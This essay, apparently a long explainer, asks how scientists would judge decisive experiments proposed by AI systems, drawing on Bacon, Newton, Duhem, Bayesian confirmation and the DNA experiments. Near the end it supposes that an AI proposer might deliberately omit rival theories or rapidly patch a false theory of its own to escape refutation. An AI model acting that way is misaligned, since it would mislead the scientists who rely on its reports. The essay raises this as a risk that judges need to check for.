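# How scientific communities would judge decisive experiments proposed by AI systems

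## What does it mean for an AI system to propose a decisive experiment?

A decisive experiment, also called a crucial experiment, is one whose outcome would decide between rival theories. Scientists have looked for such experiments since the seventeenth century, and until recently people came up with all of them. AI systems can now also propose hypotheses and experiments in large numbers, and one of their proposals may some day be able to settle a major dispute. For that to happen, scientists would have to pick the proposal out from the rest, fund it, interpret the result correctly and believe it. They could fail by rejecting a correct result or, just as easily, by accepting a wrong one.

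### Bacon's fingerpost and Newton's prism

In *The new Organon* (1620), the English philosopher Francis Bacon described "instances of the fingerpost", named after the signs that stand where roads part. They help an inquirer who cannot choose between two or more possible causes of something because those causes usually occur together. A fingerpost is a case that shows that one of them is inseparable from the effect and the other is not. Bacon thought that people sometimes find such cases by chance but mostly have to look for them.

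Bacon's first example was the tides. The sea might move sideways, like water in a shaken basin, so that a flood on one shore means an ebb on another, or it might rise from the bottom, like boiling water. Observers had found that Florida and Spain flood at the same hours. Bacon saw that the sideways theory could still explain this, since water pushed in from the Indian Ocean could flood both sides of the Atlantic at once, provided that it was ebbing somewhere else. Only the Pacific was large enough for that ebb, so if Peru and China flooded at the same time as Florida and Spain, the sideways theory would be false. He suggested checking this by asking the inhabitants of Panama and Lima. He added that the verdict seems certain "if we take it for granted that the earth is immovable". This is an auxiliary hypothesis, a background assumption needed to draw a prediction from a theory, and the French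 physicist Pierre Duhem later based his objection to crucial experiments on assumptions of that kind.

Bacon also asked whether heavy bodies fall by their own nature or because the earth attracts them. If the earth attracts them, its pull should weaken with distance. He therefore proposed setting a clock driven by lead weights and another driven by a spring to keep the same time, then carrying the first up a very high steeple to see whether it slowed down. The reasoning is good and the attraction is real. But on a steeple a hundred metres high, the pull is weaker by only about three parts in 100,000. That would slow the clock by at most three seconds a day, and clocks of the time could be off by several minutes. Anyone who tried this in 1620 would have detected no effect and might well have concluded that the earth does not attract heavy bodies.

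Isaac Newton made the Latin name famous with the *Experimentum Crucis* he described in *New Theory about Light and Colors*, a letter of February 1672. Sunlight passing through a small hole and a prism had made a patch on his wall five times as long as it was broad, though the accepted laws of refraction had led him to expect a circle. He placed a board with a small hole in it close behind the prism, another about twelve feet away, and a second prism behind that. He then slowly turned the first prism to send one part of the coloured image after another through the second hole. The light that bent most in the first prism also bent most in the second. Newton concluded that sunlight is a mixture of rays which glass bends by different amounts, and that this alone caused the long patch.

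Newton was arguing against the common view that colours arise when a medium such as glass modifies the light. But Fara (2015), in *Newton shows the light*, observes that it is not at all clear which two hypotheses the experiment was meant to separate, and Newton's critics soon raised the point.

A proposal for a crucial experiment has to name the rival theories, describe a procedure and state what each theory predicts, preferably with the assumptions listed. The useful measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a result is under one theory than under its rival. An experiment is crucial to the extent that all its likely results have ratios far from one, whichever theory they favour. Much AI experiment design falls outside this definition. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe software that designs gravitational-wave detectors, some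 of them more sensitive in theory than any that people have designed. Such a detector might one day make a crucial experiment possible, but its design doesn't test one theory against another.

### AI scientists

The term "AI scientist" has a strict sense and a loose one. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reserves it for systems that carry out the whole research cycle, from generating hypotheses through designing and running experiments to interpreting the results and revising the hypotheses, which excludes programs that only predict well. In the looser sense, which better suits questions about acceptance, an AI scientist is any AI system that generates hypotheses, proposes experiments and interprets their results, with or without human help. Such systems have already run small-scale crucial experiments. Adam, a robot that King and colleagues built in the 2000s to study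 yeast genes, chose experiments to discriminate among competing hypotheses, ran them, and revised the probability of each hypothesis.

Surveys differ on how much these systems do alone. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) rates The AI Scientist, a program that takes machine-learning research from idea to written paper, as "closed-loop" because its results feed into its next step. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) puts the same program only halfway up a five-level scale because human researchers still have to judge whether its output is valid, new and fit to accept. The two ratings are compatible because the first concerns who carries out the research and the second concerns who decides whether to believe it. A system could therefore reach the top of the first scale without moving up the second.

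By late 2026, AI systems are already proposing hypotheses and experiments. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, reports on a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that forms hypotheses about yeast, designs experiments and interprets the results with minimal human intervention. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes AI agents that generate hypotheses at scale for the company's own laboratory to test. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, reports that laboratories have confirmed several AI findings, but she calls the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal". A computer can check a mathematical proof, but in other fields, Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues, agents have made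 ideas abundant and cheap while testing them remains slow and costly. Somebody therefore already has to decide which AI proposals get laboratory time.

### Four steps to acceptance

A proposal becomes an accepted result only after someone chooses it, someone funds and runs the experiment, the people who see the result judge it decisive, and the wider community then adopts the result.

In *The ultimate litmus test*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2025) imagines a very capable AI assistant that can propose a perfect, "paradigm-busting" experiment. It can also propose 100,000 others that are a waste of time, and no one can tell in advance which is which. He pictures a pile of physics experiments, each costing a billion dollars, one of which will certainly reveal a deeper and more accurate view of reality. He also wonders whether an AI system could ever form a deep conviction about one idea, given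 its "cheerful willingness to offer another alternative".

Running Sloan's whole pile would cost a hundred trillion dollars, which is close to what the world produces in a year. Even a fairly good panel, one that kept the one good proposal and rejected 99 per cent of the bad ones, would leave about a thousand experiments to run, at a cost of a trillion dollars. The puzzle depends on Sloan's stipulation that nobody can tell the proposals apart, and real scientists at least think they can. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* reports that when Mario Krenn asked more than a hundred research group leaders to rate AI-generated research ideas, most ideas got 1 out of 5 and about a quarter got 4 or 5. But the leaders were rating how interesting the ideas were, and an interesting idea may still not be worth a billion dollars. Mistakes at this step are also hard to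 learn from, because if nobody picks a good proposal, there is no result to show that it was good.

Money is the next obstacle. Many scientists already struggle to get enough time in experimental facilities, Google DeepMind notes, and it is an open question how national funders should treat an agent-generated list of a field's top hypotheses when the tests are very expensive. A funder with a fixed budget may reasonably prefer ten cheap, suggestive experiments to a single decisive one. Getting the experiment to work can also be difficult. Physicists needed four years to get results from a quantum experiment that Krenn's program had designed overnight. When robots run the experiment, King points out, software can wrongly translate a valid design for a particular instrument, and a robot can issue the right command and still fail physically. A botched run may do more harm than no run, since it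 can discredit a good idea, as Bacon's steeple clock would have done.

Scientists can misread a result by blaming the apparatus when the theory is at fault, or the theory when the apparatus is at fault. They can also be misled by getting exactly the result they were told to look for. Bacon proposed a test of whether the heavens turn around the earth each day or the earth itself turns. He argued that the heavens turn if the ocean drifts slowly from east to west, the tropical air a little faster, the planets faster the more distant they are, and the stars fastest of all. Much of this pattern can be observed, including the westward trade winds and the moon's lag behind the stars. But a turning earth would produce the same appearances, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and the test does not distinguish the two theories.

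The result of an experiment proposed by an AI may be harder to interpret if nobody can follow the reasoning behind the proposal. Krenn and Champion report that after six months of analysis, the researchers could calculate that the new detector designs worked but could not see why. That is tolerable in an instrument that anyone can check by calculation, but it is more of a problem in a crucial experiment, because judging the result means judging the assumptions behind it, and people can hardly judge assumptions they have not identified.

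Even a result that its first readers find decisive may stall in the wider community. Robert Hooke, the Royal Society's curator of experiments, attacked Newton's letter within a week. Other critics followed, and experimenters in France obtained conflicting results. Newton was partly to blame. Fara describes how he left out the type of glass and the shape of the prisms, then told rivals who could not repeat his results that they had the wrong sort of prism. He gave full specifications only in his *Opticks* of 1704, more than thirty years later. With AI, people may also dispute who made the discovery, even when the finding is sound. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a Copenhagen scientist disputes the company's enzyme claim, saying that his team had been sharing its research with the AI model and that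 the finding matched their work.

### The costs and benefits of doubt

A claim may be correct or wrong, and the community may accept or reject it, which gives four outcomes. Rejection here includes leaving a claim undecided for years.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct claim** | Others can build on it | A discovery is lost or delayed |
| **Wrong claim** | Others build on an error | The error stops there |

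Newton's 1672 letter illustrates both kinds of mistake. Many of its first readers resisted his claim about rays, which was correct. But a reader who simply trusted Newton would also have accepted his belief that nobody could rid lenses of the coloured fringes that spoil an image, an error that stood until a London optician produced a lens without them in 1758.

People already accept results they should not. Quanta Magazine reported on a study by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which materials scientists with an AI tool discovered 44 per cent more materials than colleagues without one. In May 2025 the university said it had no confidence in the data, and the magazine added a warning to its article.

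Scepticism keeps out errors, but it also makes a community miss discoveries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists face 1,000 claims, of which 50 are correct. A trusting community accepts 90 per cent of the correct claims and 10 per cent of the wrong ones, so it believes 45 truths and 95 errors. A stricter community accepts 60 per cent of the correct claims and 2 per cent of the wrong ones, so it believes 30 truths and 19 errors. It misses 15 discoveries that the trusting community accepts, but avoids 76 of its errors. Whether the stricter standard is better depends on how important those discoveries are. It is probably worse if they include the experiment in Sloan's pile.

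The benefit of skepticism tends to be overlooked because people remember the scientists who scoffed at true claims, while hardly anyone writes about those who rightly dismissed false claims that were then forgotten. A collection of famous rejections will therefore make past communities look worse at judging claims than they were.

### What the DNA case can and cannot settle

Perhaps the best-known rejection of this sort, if it was one, concerns DNA. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues in New York identified DNA as the transforming principle, the substance that turns one type of pneumococcus, a bacterium, into another. Biologists disagreed for years about what that meant for heredity. We can learn much from the case about how scientists interpret a surprising result and how a community takes it up, but little about how they choose and fund experiments. Avery ran the experiment in his own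 laboratory, so he did not have to persuade a stranger to select his idea from many others and pay for it.

Newton, like Avery, ran his own experiments, using his own prisms in his own darkened room. An AI system without a laboratory is more like Bacon, who wrote out tests for other people to carry out, including one that required inquiries in Panama. Evidence on those first two steps has to come mainly from how scientists and funders treat other people's proposals and, increasingly, those of AI systems.

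## Can a single experiment decide between rival theories?

Bacon admitted that his test of the tides rested on an assumption about the earth. Duhem thought that every experiment in physics rests on many such assumptions, and concluded that crucial experiments in physics are impossible. If he was right, no AI system can propose one, however capable it is.

### Duhem's two arguments

In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), Duhem argued that a physicist testing a hypothesis cannot derive a prediction from it alone. The derivation also requires the theories behind the instruments and a good deal of other accepted physics. Suppose a theory T and all these auxiliary hypotheses, A, together imply an observation O. If O fails to appear, T and A cannot both be true, but it does not follow that T is false.

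One of his examples concerns polarized light. Franz Neumann had proposed that its vibrations lie in a particular plane, and Otto Wiener deduced that, if so, certain bright and dark bands should appear on a photographic plate. They did not, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. Henri Poincaré then pointed out that Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light depends on the kinetic energy of the vibration. If brightness depended on potential energy instead, Neumann's hypothesis could be kept. This alternative has some basis in the modern theory of light, in which an electric field and a magnetic field both vibrate. The magnetic field vibrates in Neumann's plane, and the photographic plate responds to the electric field.

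Duhem's main example was an experiment that many physicists thought had settled what light is. In Newton's emission theory, light consists of fast particles, and water attracts them as they reach its surface. The pull speeds up their motion into the water but leaves their motion along the surface unchanged. If a ray makes the angle i with the perpendicular in air and the angle r in water, then

speed in air × sin i = speed in water × sin r.

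When light passes from air into water, the sine of the angle of incidence is about 1.33 times the sine of the angle of refraction. Newton's particle theory therefore predicts that light travels about a third faster in water than in air, while the wave theory of Huygens and Fresnel predicts that it travels at about three-quarters of its speed in air.

François Arago proposed comparing the speeds of light in air and water, and in 1850 Léon Foucault did so using a rapidly turning mirror. Light went from this mirror to a fixed one and back. By the time it returned, the first mirror had turned slightly and deflected the beam to one side, and slower light was deflected further. Light that had travelled through air made a colourless spot, and light that had passed through water made a greenish one. The greenish spot was deflected further, which showed that light travels more slowly in water.

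Duhem accepted Foucault's result but denied that it refuted the hypothesis that light consists of particles. He argued that it showed only that something in Newton's system was wrong, possibly Newton's assumptions about the forces between light and matter. Duhem was sure that physicists could have built a particle theory that agreed with the result if they had thought it worth the trouble, though he didn't build one himself.

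In his second argument, Duhem assumes for the sake of argument that every auxiliary is beyond doubt. Foucault's result would then refute the particle theory, but it would still not prove that light is a wave in an ether, the medium that was supposed to fill space. Two rival hypotheses in physics, unlike two contradictory theorems in geometry, may both be false, because physicists can never be sure that they have thought of all the possibilities. Duhem's third possibility was James Clerk Maxwell's theory, in which light is a periodic electrical disturbance. The example is not ideal, since Maxwell's disturbance is also a wave that travels more slowly in water. A better one came in 1905, when Albert Einstein argued that light carries its energy in separate packets. Physicists now accept both the packets and Foucault's result, a combination that nobody had in mind in 1850.

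Duhem thought that where logic leaves the choice between theories open, physicists eventually settle it by "good sense". Jean-Baptiste Biot had defended the emission theory for years by adding corrections to it, and he gave it up after Foucault's experiment. Duhem wrote that logic did not force Biot to do so, but that holding out longer would have shown a lack of good sense. Physicists do not all come to such a judgment at the same time, and vanity slows them down. If Duhem is right, a community may argue for years over a sound result without anyone making a logical mistake.

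Some philosophers think that Duhem set the standard too high. *Crucial Experiments* (2026) argues that a crucial experiment has to confirm one of the rivals under test and refute the others, but need not rule out every conceivable rival. Cassini (2015) makes a related point about Foucault's experiment. People can describe the result of a crucial experiment in words that favour neither theory, so it stays fairly stable while its interpretation changes. For example, Foucault's result that light travels more slowly in water than in air holds whatever light turns out to be.

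### Quine's stronger claim

The American philosopher W. V. Quine claimed much more than Duhem had, although philosophers often speak of the "Duhem–Quine thesis". In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), Quine wrote that "any statement can be held true come what may" if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere among our beliefs. Someone could dismiss an awkward observation as a hallucination, or even revise the laws of logic. Duhem wrote only about physics, and his general argument was that a failed prediction does not show which premise is false. This is weaker than the claim that any premise can always be kept.

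Adolf Grünbaum attacked the stronger claim in "The Duhemian Argument" (1960). Suppose that a theory T and auxiliary assumptions A imply O, but experimenters observe something incompatible with O. To save T, a defender needs new auxiliaries which, together with T, imply what the experimenters actually saw. Logic guarantees only trivial ones, such as "if T is true, then this happens", so the defender has to find nontrivial ones in each case. Duhem was confident that a revised emission theory could be found, and Grünbaum would not accept that kind of promise. Grünbaum also offered a counterexample from the geometry of space, which other philosophers disputed, but his logical point does not depend on it. Quine replied in a letter that the thesis, as he had used it, was probably trivial.

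Larry Laudan objected in "Demystifying Underdetermination" (1990) that philosophers treat what is possible as if it were reasonable. Underdetermination means that the evidence fits more than one theory. People can always keep a theory logically consistent with the evidence by giving up enough other beliefs, but the theory may no longer explain the evidence, and the evidence may not support it as well as it supports the rival. For example, someone could save the emission theory by claiming that Foucault hallucinated. Their beliefs would be consistent but would not explain the greenish spot.

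Together, Grünbaum and Laudan refute the idea that experiments never give anyone a good reason to prefer one theory over another. They do not refute Duhem's own arguments, so there is still the practical problem of distinguishing reasonable attempts to save a theory from unreasonable ones.

### When a rescue is reasonable

In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the earth's motion through the ether. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along two arms at right angles, brought them back together and looked at the pattern of fringes. If an arm has length L, the earth moves at speed v and light at speed c, then the round trip takes

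(2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²) along the direction of motion, and

(2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²) across it.

According to the ether theory, light takes slightly longer to travel out and back along the direction of the Earth's motion than across it, so turning the apparatus through a right angle should shift the interference fringes. Michelson and Morley expected a shift of 0.4 of a fringe but found less than a twentieth of that, and probably less than a fortieth.

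Hendrik Lorentz saved the ether theory in 1892 by supposing that bodies moving through the ether shrink along their direction of motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²). George FitzGerald had suggested much the same three years earlier. Putting the shorter arm into the first formula makes the two times equal. The shrinkage is about five parts in a billion, and a ruler couldn't detect it because the ruler would shrink too.

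Lorentz had a physical reason for proposing the contraction, though it looks like an excuse invented to fit the result. He argued that if the forces between molecules pass through the ether as electric forces do, motion should alter them and so alter the size of bodies. The idea could also be tested. Lord Rayleigh in 1902 and DeWitt Brace in 1904 reasoned that a transparent body squeezed in one direction should split light into two rays, but they found no such effect. Lorentz then revised his theory further until it agreed with these results. In 1905 Einstein derived the same contraction formula from two general principles, without needing an ether. Measurements of this kind could not distinguish Einstein's theory from Lorentz's final version, and physicists came to prefer Einstein's for its simplicity and for what they could build on it. The rescue failed to save the ether in the long run,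 but its formula was right, and a rule against all rescues would have rejected it.

The philosopher Donald Gillies uses a neater comparison from astronomy. Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted, and astronomers kept the theory by supposing that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 they found that planet, Neptune. When Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, they looked for another unknown planet near the sun, but there was none. Einstein's general theory of relativity later gave an extra advance of Mercury's orbit of 42.89 seconds of arc per century, well within the observed range. Gershman (2019) cites Neptune as evidence that ad hoc auxiliary hypotheses, which psychologists commonly regard as a flaw in human reasoning, can also lead to discoveries.

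Nobody could have known beforehand which of these two rescues would work. Both were reasonable to try because each proposed a new planet that would be visible through a telescope if it existed. Continuing to believe in the second planet after decades of failed searches would have been much less reasonable. A rescue therefore seems worth taking seriously when it has consequences beyond the observation it was invented to explain, and people are willing to check them. How much to believe a rescue before those checks are done remains an open question.

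### Dividing the loss between theory and auxiliary

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. For a theory T, an auxiliary A and an observed result E it reads

P(T and A | E) = P(E | T and A) × P(T and A) / P(E),

where P(T and A | E) is the probability that both are true, given the result. The same formula works for the other three cases, in which the theory, the auxiliary or both are false. Adding the two cases in which T is true gives the new probability of T.

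The philosopher Jon Dorling applied this in 1979 to a nineteenth-century puzzle about the moon, and returned to the example in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982). Astronomers had observed the moon very slowly speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, and people celebrated the result. Then John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected theory no longer fitted the observations. Astronomers hardly lost any confidence in Newton's theory. They gave up the auxiliary hypothesis that tidal friction and similar influences on the earth's rotation were too small to matter.

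To examine whether this was dogmatism, Dorling supposed that an astronomer of the time gave Newton's theory a prior probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary hypothesis 0.6, and regarded the two as independent. Together, the theory and the auxiliary rule the result out. Dorling judged the result 50 times as probable if the auxiliary was false as if the auxiliary was true and Newton was wrong, because hardly any rival to Newton's theory predicted that the moon would speed up either. The calculation depends only on the ratio of these two probabilities of the result, not on their absolute sizes.

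| | Probability before | Relative probability of the result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory true, auxiliary true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Theory true, auxiliary false | 0.36 | 50 | 18 |
| Theory false, auxiliary true | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Both false | 0.04 | 50 | 2 |

The products add up to 20.06. After this single result, the theory's probability is 18 / 20.06, or 0.897, barely down from 0.9. The auxiliary's probability is 0.06 / 20.06, or 0.003, down from 0.6.

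Dorling found that the theory's head start has little to do with this result. If the theory starts with a probability of 0.6 and the auxiliary with 0.9, the theory falls only to 0.56, while the auxiliary still falls to 0.067. The rival theories' predictions matter far more. As a contrast, Dorling gives Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Rival theories led people to expect the improvement that took place, so it counted heavily against Marx.

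In a crucial experiment, a rival theory does predict the result. Dorling's priors lead to a different outcome if Newton's theory has a single rival that, with the same auxiliary, makes the result certain, and if the result has a probability of one in twenty when the auxiliary is false. The probability of Newton's theory then falls from 0.9 to 0.22, while that of the auxiliary rises from 0.6 to 0.75. The failed prediction and the astronomer's initial confidence in Newton are the same as before. People who ignore an anomaly for years and then abandon their theory when somebody produces a good alternative may therefore be reasoning well.

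Michael Strevens, in "The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses" (2001), separated two effects that Dorling's calculation runs together. A result may show that T and A are not both true, and it may also favour or count against each of them in other ways, for instance through what the rivals predicted. Strevens isolated the first effect. If T and A are independent and all that we learn is that they are not both true, then

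new P(T) = P(T) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(T) × P(A)).

With Dorling's priors, Strevens's formula lowers the theory's probability to 0.78 and the auxiliary's to 0.13, and swapping the priors swaps the results. Here the less probable hypothesis loses more, and the theory loses more the surer we are of the auxiliary. If the auxiliary is certain, the theory's probability drops to zero, which is the simple refutation that Duhem said physicists never get. Dorling's own figure for the theory is 0.897, higher than Strevens's 0.78 because Newton's rivals predicted the result poorly. The formula is therefore a good guide when a result does little except refute the combination of theory and auxiliary, but not when a rival has predicted the result.

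### Blame by testing

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks this Bayesian analysis misses the point. In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* (1997), she calls Dorling's example a "homework problem", in which one looks for probabilities that reproduce what scientists did. If you swap the theory's numbers with the auxiliary's, the same theorem counts the result against the theory instead of the auxiliary. So the calculation cannot show who was right unless somebody first justifies the numbers. Laudan, in *How about bust?* (1997), agrees with her that the Bayesian treatment does not solve the problem.

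In Mayo's view, scientists should blame an auxiliary hypothesis only when the claim that it is false has passed a severe test. A hypothesis passes such a test if the result fits it and would very probably have fitted it less well had the hypothesis been false. Opinions of the main theory are irrelevant. Mayo (1996) applies this to the moon in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*. Weak evidence that tidal friction was negligible is a good reason not to blame Newton's theory yet, but it doesn't justify being 99.7 per cent sure that something was disturbing the earth's rotation, which required studying the tides.

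Mayo's main historical case is the solar eclipse of 1919. Einstein's theory implied that starlight passing the sun should bend twice as much as under Newton's law of gravitation, and the British expeditions reported the larger figure. Newton's defenders proposed other causes, such as the moon's shadow cooling the air, which then acted as a lens. Critics replied that this required a fall in temperature that nobody had observed, and that the lens effect was far too small. Sir Oliver Lodge believed that a Newtonian ether let him communicate with his dead son, and he was surely confident enough in it to satisfy Dorling's conditions. But Mayo observes that neither he nor anyone else offered that confidence as evidence. The two sides argued about temperatures and lenses for about three years, until the alternatives had failed.

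One set of photographs from the same expeditions, taken at Sobral in Brazil, agreed with Newton's value. Arthur Eddington and his colleagues discarded it because the sun's heat had distorted a mirror and changed the focus. This looks suspicious, and people have argued about it ever since. Mayo defends the decision by arguing that the plates showed the change of focus, that this change ruled out the standard method of measuring the deflection, and that Newton's many supporters had every motive to object but found no grounds to do so.

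Mayo is right about how scientists should settle such disputes. Her method gives less help before the tests are in, when people still have to decide what to work on and which tests to pay for. They then need to estimate which assumption is likely to be at fault, and a Bayesian calculation at least requires them to state that estimate. The two approaches may also be more compatible than they look. *Duhem's problem revisited* (Dietrich and Honenberger, 2020) surveys the proposed solutions and finds that they all depend on extra information about the system under test. A severe test of an auxiliary assumption is an excellent source of such information, and a Bayesian would update their probabilities on its result.

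### Meselson and Stahl's experiment

Duhem thought that tests in physiology were simpler than in physics, though he noted that physiologists who use a thermometer trust the physicists. Molecular biology textbooks treat several experiments as crucial. Weber, in *The Crux of Crucial Experiments* (2009), examines one of the most admired of these, which Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl performed in 1957 and published in 1958.

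James Watson and Francis Crick proposed in 1953 that DNA consists of two strands wound around each other. They suggested that when a cell copies its DNA, the strands separate and each serves as a template for a new partner. Biologists call this semi-conservative replication because each daughter molecule has one old strand and one new one. The biologist Max Delbrück doubted that the strands could untwist fast enough, and proposed a dispersive scheme in which pieces of old and new material alternate within each molecule. Gunther Stent proposed a conservative scheme, in which the old molecule stays whole and the cell makes an entirely new one.

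Meselson and Stahl grew bacteria on a heavy form of nitrogen until their DNA was heavy, moved them to ordinary nitrogen, and took samples as the bacteria multiplied. They spun the DNA for many hours in a salt solution, which became denser towards the outer end of the tube. DNA collects where the solution's density matches its own, so heavy and light molecules form separate bands.

| | Expected after one generation | Expected after two generations |
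|---|---|---|
| Semi-conservative | One half-heavy band | A half-heavy band and a light band |
| Conservative | A heavy band and a light band | A heavy band and a larger light band |
| Dispersive | One half-heavy band | One band, lighter than before |

Meselson and Stahl saw a half-heavy band of DNA after one generation, and a half-heavy and a light band after two. When they heated the half-heavy DNA to separate its strands, they obtained the same bands as from a heated mixture of heavy and light DNA. This counted against Delbrück's scheme, in which old and new material should have stayed mixed within each strand. Almost every biologist accepted Watson and Crick's scheme.

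Duhem's first argument still applies. Meselson and Stahl had assumed that each band consisted of single double-stranded molecules. If old heavy molecules had instead stuck end to end to new light ones, the conservative scheme could also have produced a half-heavy band. Nobody ruled this out until about five years later, when Meselson's student Ron Rolfe broke the DNA into smaller fragments and found that its density did not change. In print, Meselson and Stahl were careful to claim only that the parental nitrogen divides equally between the daughter molecules. They were also wrong about the length of their molecules, because the needle they used to load the sample had broken them. Luckily, this did not affect the result, since the method sorts DNA by density, not length.

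Weber nevertheless thinks that the experiment was decisive in 1957, by inference to the best explanation, the rule that we should infer the hypothesis which, if true, would best explain what we observe. The semi-conservative scheme, together with what Meselson and Stahl knew about their apparatus, describes a chain of causes that produces exactly the bands they saw. The conservative scheme produces them only if molecules stick together end to end, and it gives no reason why they should. The assumption about single molecules did not need to be tested first, because the evidence supported it and the semi-conservative scheme together, as parts of one explanation.

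Weber's argument needs a rival theory that explains the result unaided, and Meselson and Stahl had one. Neptune was also an addition to a theory that could not explain the data unaided, but the argument does not count against it. No rival theory explained the motion of Uranus without an extra planet, as Einstein's later did for Mercury. A more serious worry is that scientists may find an explanation satisfying because they already believed it. Weber replies that he means a complete causal mechanism, not a feeling of understanding. It helps his case that Meselson and Stahl had themselves been quite sceptical of Watson and Crick's scheme. Still, it seems fair to say that they had very strong evidence in 1957 and that Rolfe's test removed a reasonable doubt.

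Duhem's second argument is that the true scheme might have been missing from the list. The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush has suggested that the list was complete, because all, some or none of an original strand must appear in a daughter molecule. Weber disagrees, because a cell might, for instance, break down the old molecule altogether and make two new ones, or copy the DNA through an intermediate substance. He argues instead that background knowledge left few serious candidates. Any scheme had to preserve the sequence of the DNA's building blocks and fit what chemists knew about the molecule, and only Watson and Crick's did that and also explained the bands without extra assumptions.

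This reply assumes that the background knowledge is right, which Kyle Stanford questions in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of their day supported just as well and that later scientists accepted. His main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity, including Charles Darwin's. Darwin and his successors also had background knowledge that seemed to leave few options.

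The objection is much stronger against some theories than against others. Meselson and Stahl asked where the atoms of a known molecule go when a cell copies it, and it is hard to think of an answer that fits the bands they observed and differs much from the accepted one. Darwin asked what heredity is while knowing almost nothing about its mechanism. Stanford himself allows that scientists can reliably eliminate rivals when they have good reason to think they have covered the possibilities. A crucial experiment can therefore settle a narrow question but leave open the larger theory that prompted it, as Foucault's did.

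### If the proposer is more able than the judges

Even an AI system that understands a field better than anyone in it cannot design an experiment whose result logically compels people to give up one particular premise. It also cannot prove that its list of rival theories is complete. Scientists who hesitate over its results are therefore not necessarily irrational or slow.

Judges may disagree with the AI system about what a result shows because they know less about the auxiliaries, even when everyone applies Bayes' theorem correctly. In the earlier experiment with a single rival that makes the result certain, say everyone gives the theory a prior probability of 0.9. If the AI system has good grounds to be 99 per cent sure of the auxiliary, it should give the theory a probability of about half of one per cent after the result. Judges who are 60 per cent sure of the auxiliary should give the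 theory 22 per cent, and judges who can't follow the auxiliary at all and think it only 10 per cent likely should give the theory 74 per cent.

Separate tests of the auxiliary assumption might lead these judges to agree, but more argument about the result will not. People can often check an assumption that they could never have thought of. Meselson worked out from physical theory how DNA should spread out in the salt solution, then confirmed it with DNA from a virus. A biologist who could not follow the derivation could still see that the measured curve matched the predicted one. An able AI system might therefore do better to propose an experiment whose assumptions its judges can test than one it privately considers more powerful.

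Underdetermination does not justify dismissing a result just because some assumption might be false. Every experiment has assumptions, so the same complaint would apply to every result the critic already accepts. A critic can object usefully by naming the doubtful assumption and explaining how its failure would have produced the observed result, as in the objection about molecules joined end to end.

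The opposite mistake, accepting a wrong result, becomes easier when the proposer is more capable. An AI system might think of alternatives that no human has considered, which would reduce Stanford's problem. But if it leaves out a rival, accidentally or deliberately, its judges are unlikely to notice. Calculating the expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty expected from an experiment, would not reveal the omission, because the calculation covers only the rivals on the list. The system could also be very good at adjusting a theory to fit results that contradict it. Lorentz took twelve years to adjust his theory to successive results. A system that could do the same in an afternoon could keep defending a false theory of its own as long as people judged the theory only by its fit with known results. They would have to insist on new predictions and test those before accepting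 the adjusted theory.

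## What did the 1944 DNA experiment show, and what did its doubters say?

When Meselson and Stahl asked how a cell copies its DNA, most biologists already agreed that genes consist of DNA. Few had thought so in 1944, when Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty of the Rockefeller Institute in New York published the first experimental evidence for it. Their conclusion depended on an ordinary auxiliary hypothesis, that their sample was pure. Scientists then argued about whether a trace of protein could have done what the three credited to DNA, and about what the result would mean if they were right.

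### Griffith's mice

Pneumococci come in several numbered types. They normally have a capsule made of sugars, which differ from type to type. Bacteria with a capsule form smooth colonies and can kill a mouse, while those without one form rough colonies and are usually harmless.

The English pathologist Fred Griffith came upon transformation in a control experiment, as Bearn (1985) recounts in *Avery, MacLeod, and McCarty*. Griffith thought that rough bacteria could rebuild their capsules by feeding on capsule material from dead bacteria. He injected mice with a small dose of living rough bacteria and a large dose of heat-killed smooth bacteria of the same type, and the mice died, as he expected. For the control he used dead bacteria of a different type, whose remains should have been useless to the living ones. Those mice died too, and their blood contained living smooth bacteria of the type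 he had injected dead. The descendants of these bacteria kept the new type.

Griffith published this in 1928. The obvious suspicion was that a few of the heated bacteria had survived. Avery had spent much of his career showing that the types were fixed, and he refused for months to believe the result. But a laboratory in Berlin repeated it, and so did Martin Dawson in Avery's own department. Dawson and Richard Sia then produced transformation in a test tube, without mice. In 1932 Lionel Alloway produced it with an extract that he had filtered to remove all cells, which ruled out surviving bacteria as the cause. Something dissolved in the extract was giving bacteria a new trait that they passed on to their descendants.

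Hardly any of these people thought they were transferring genes. *The Identity of the Transforming Substance* (Olby, 1974) quotes several who, like Griffith, supposed that a rough bacterium could still make every kind of capsule and only needed the right stimulus. On that view, the transforming principle was a trigger, and they could learn nothing about heredity from its chemistry.

### Genes, proteins and DNA

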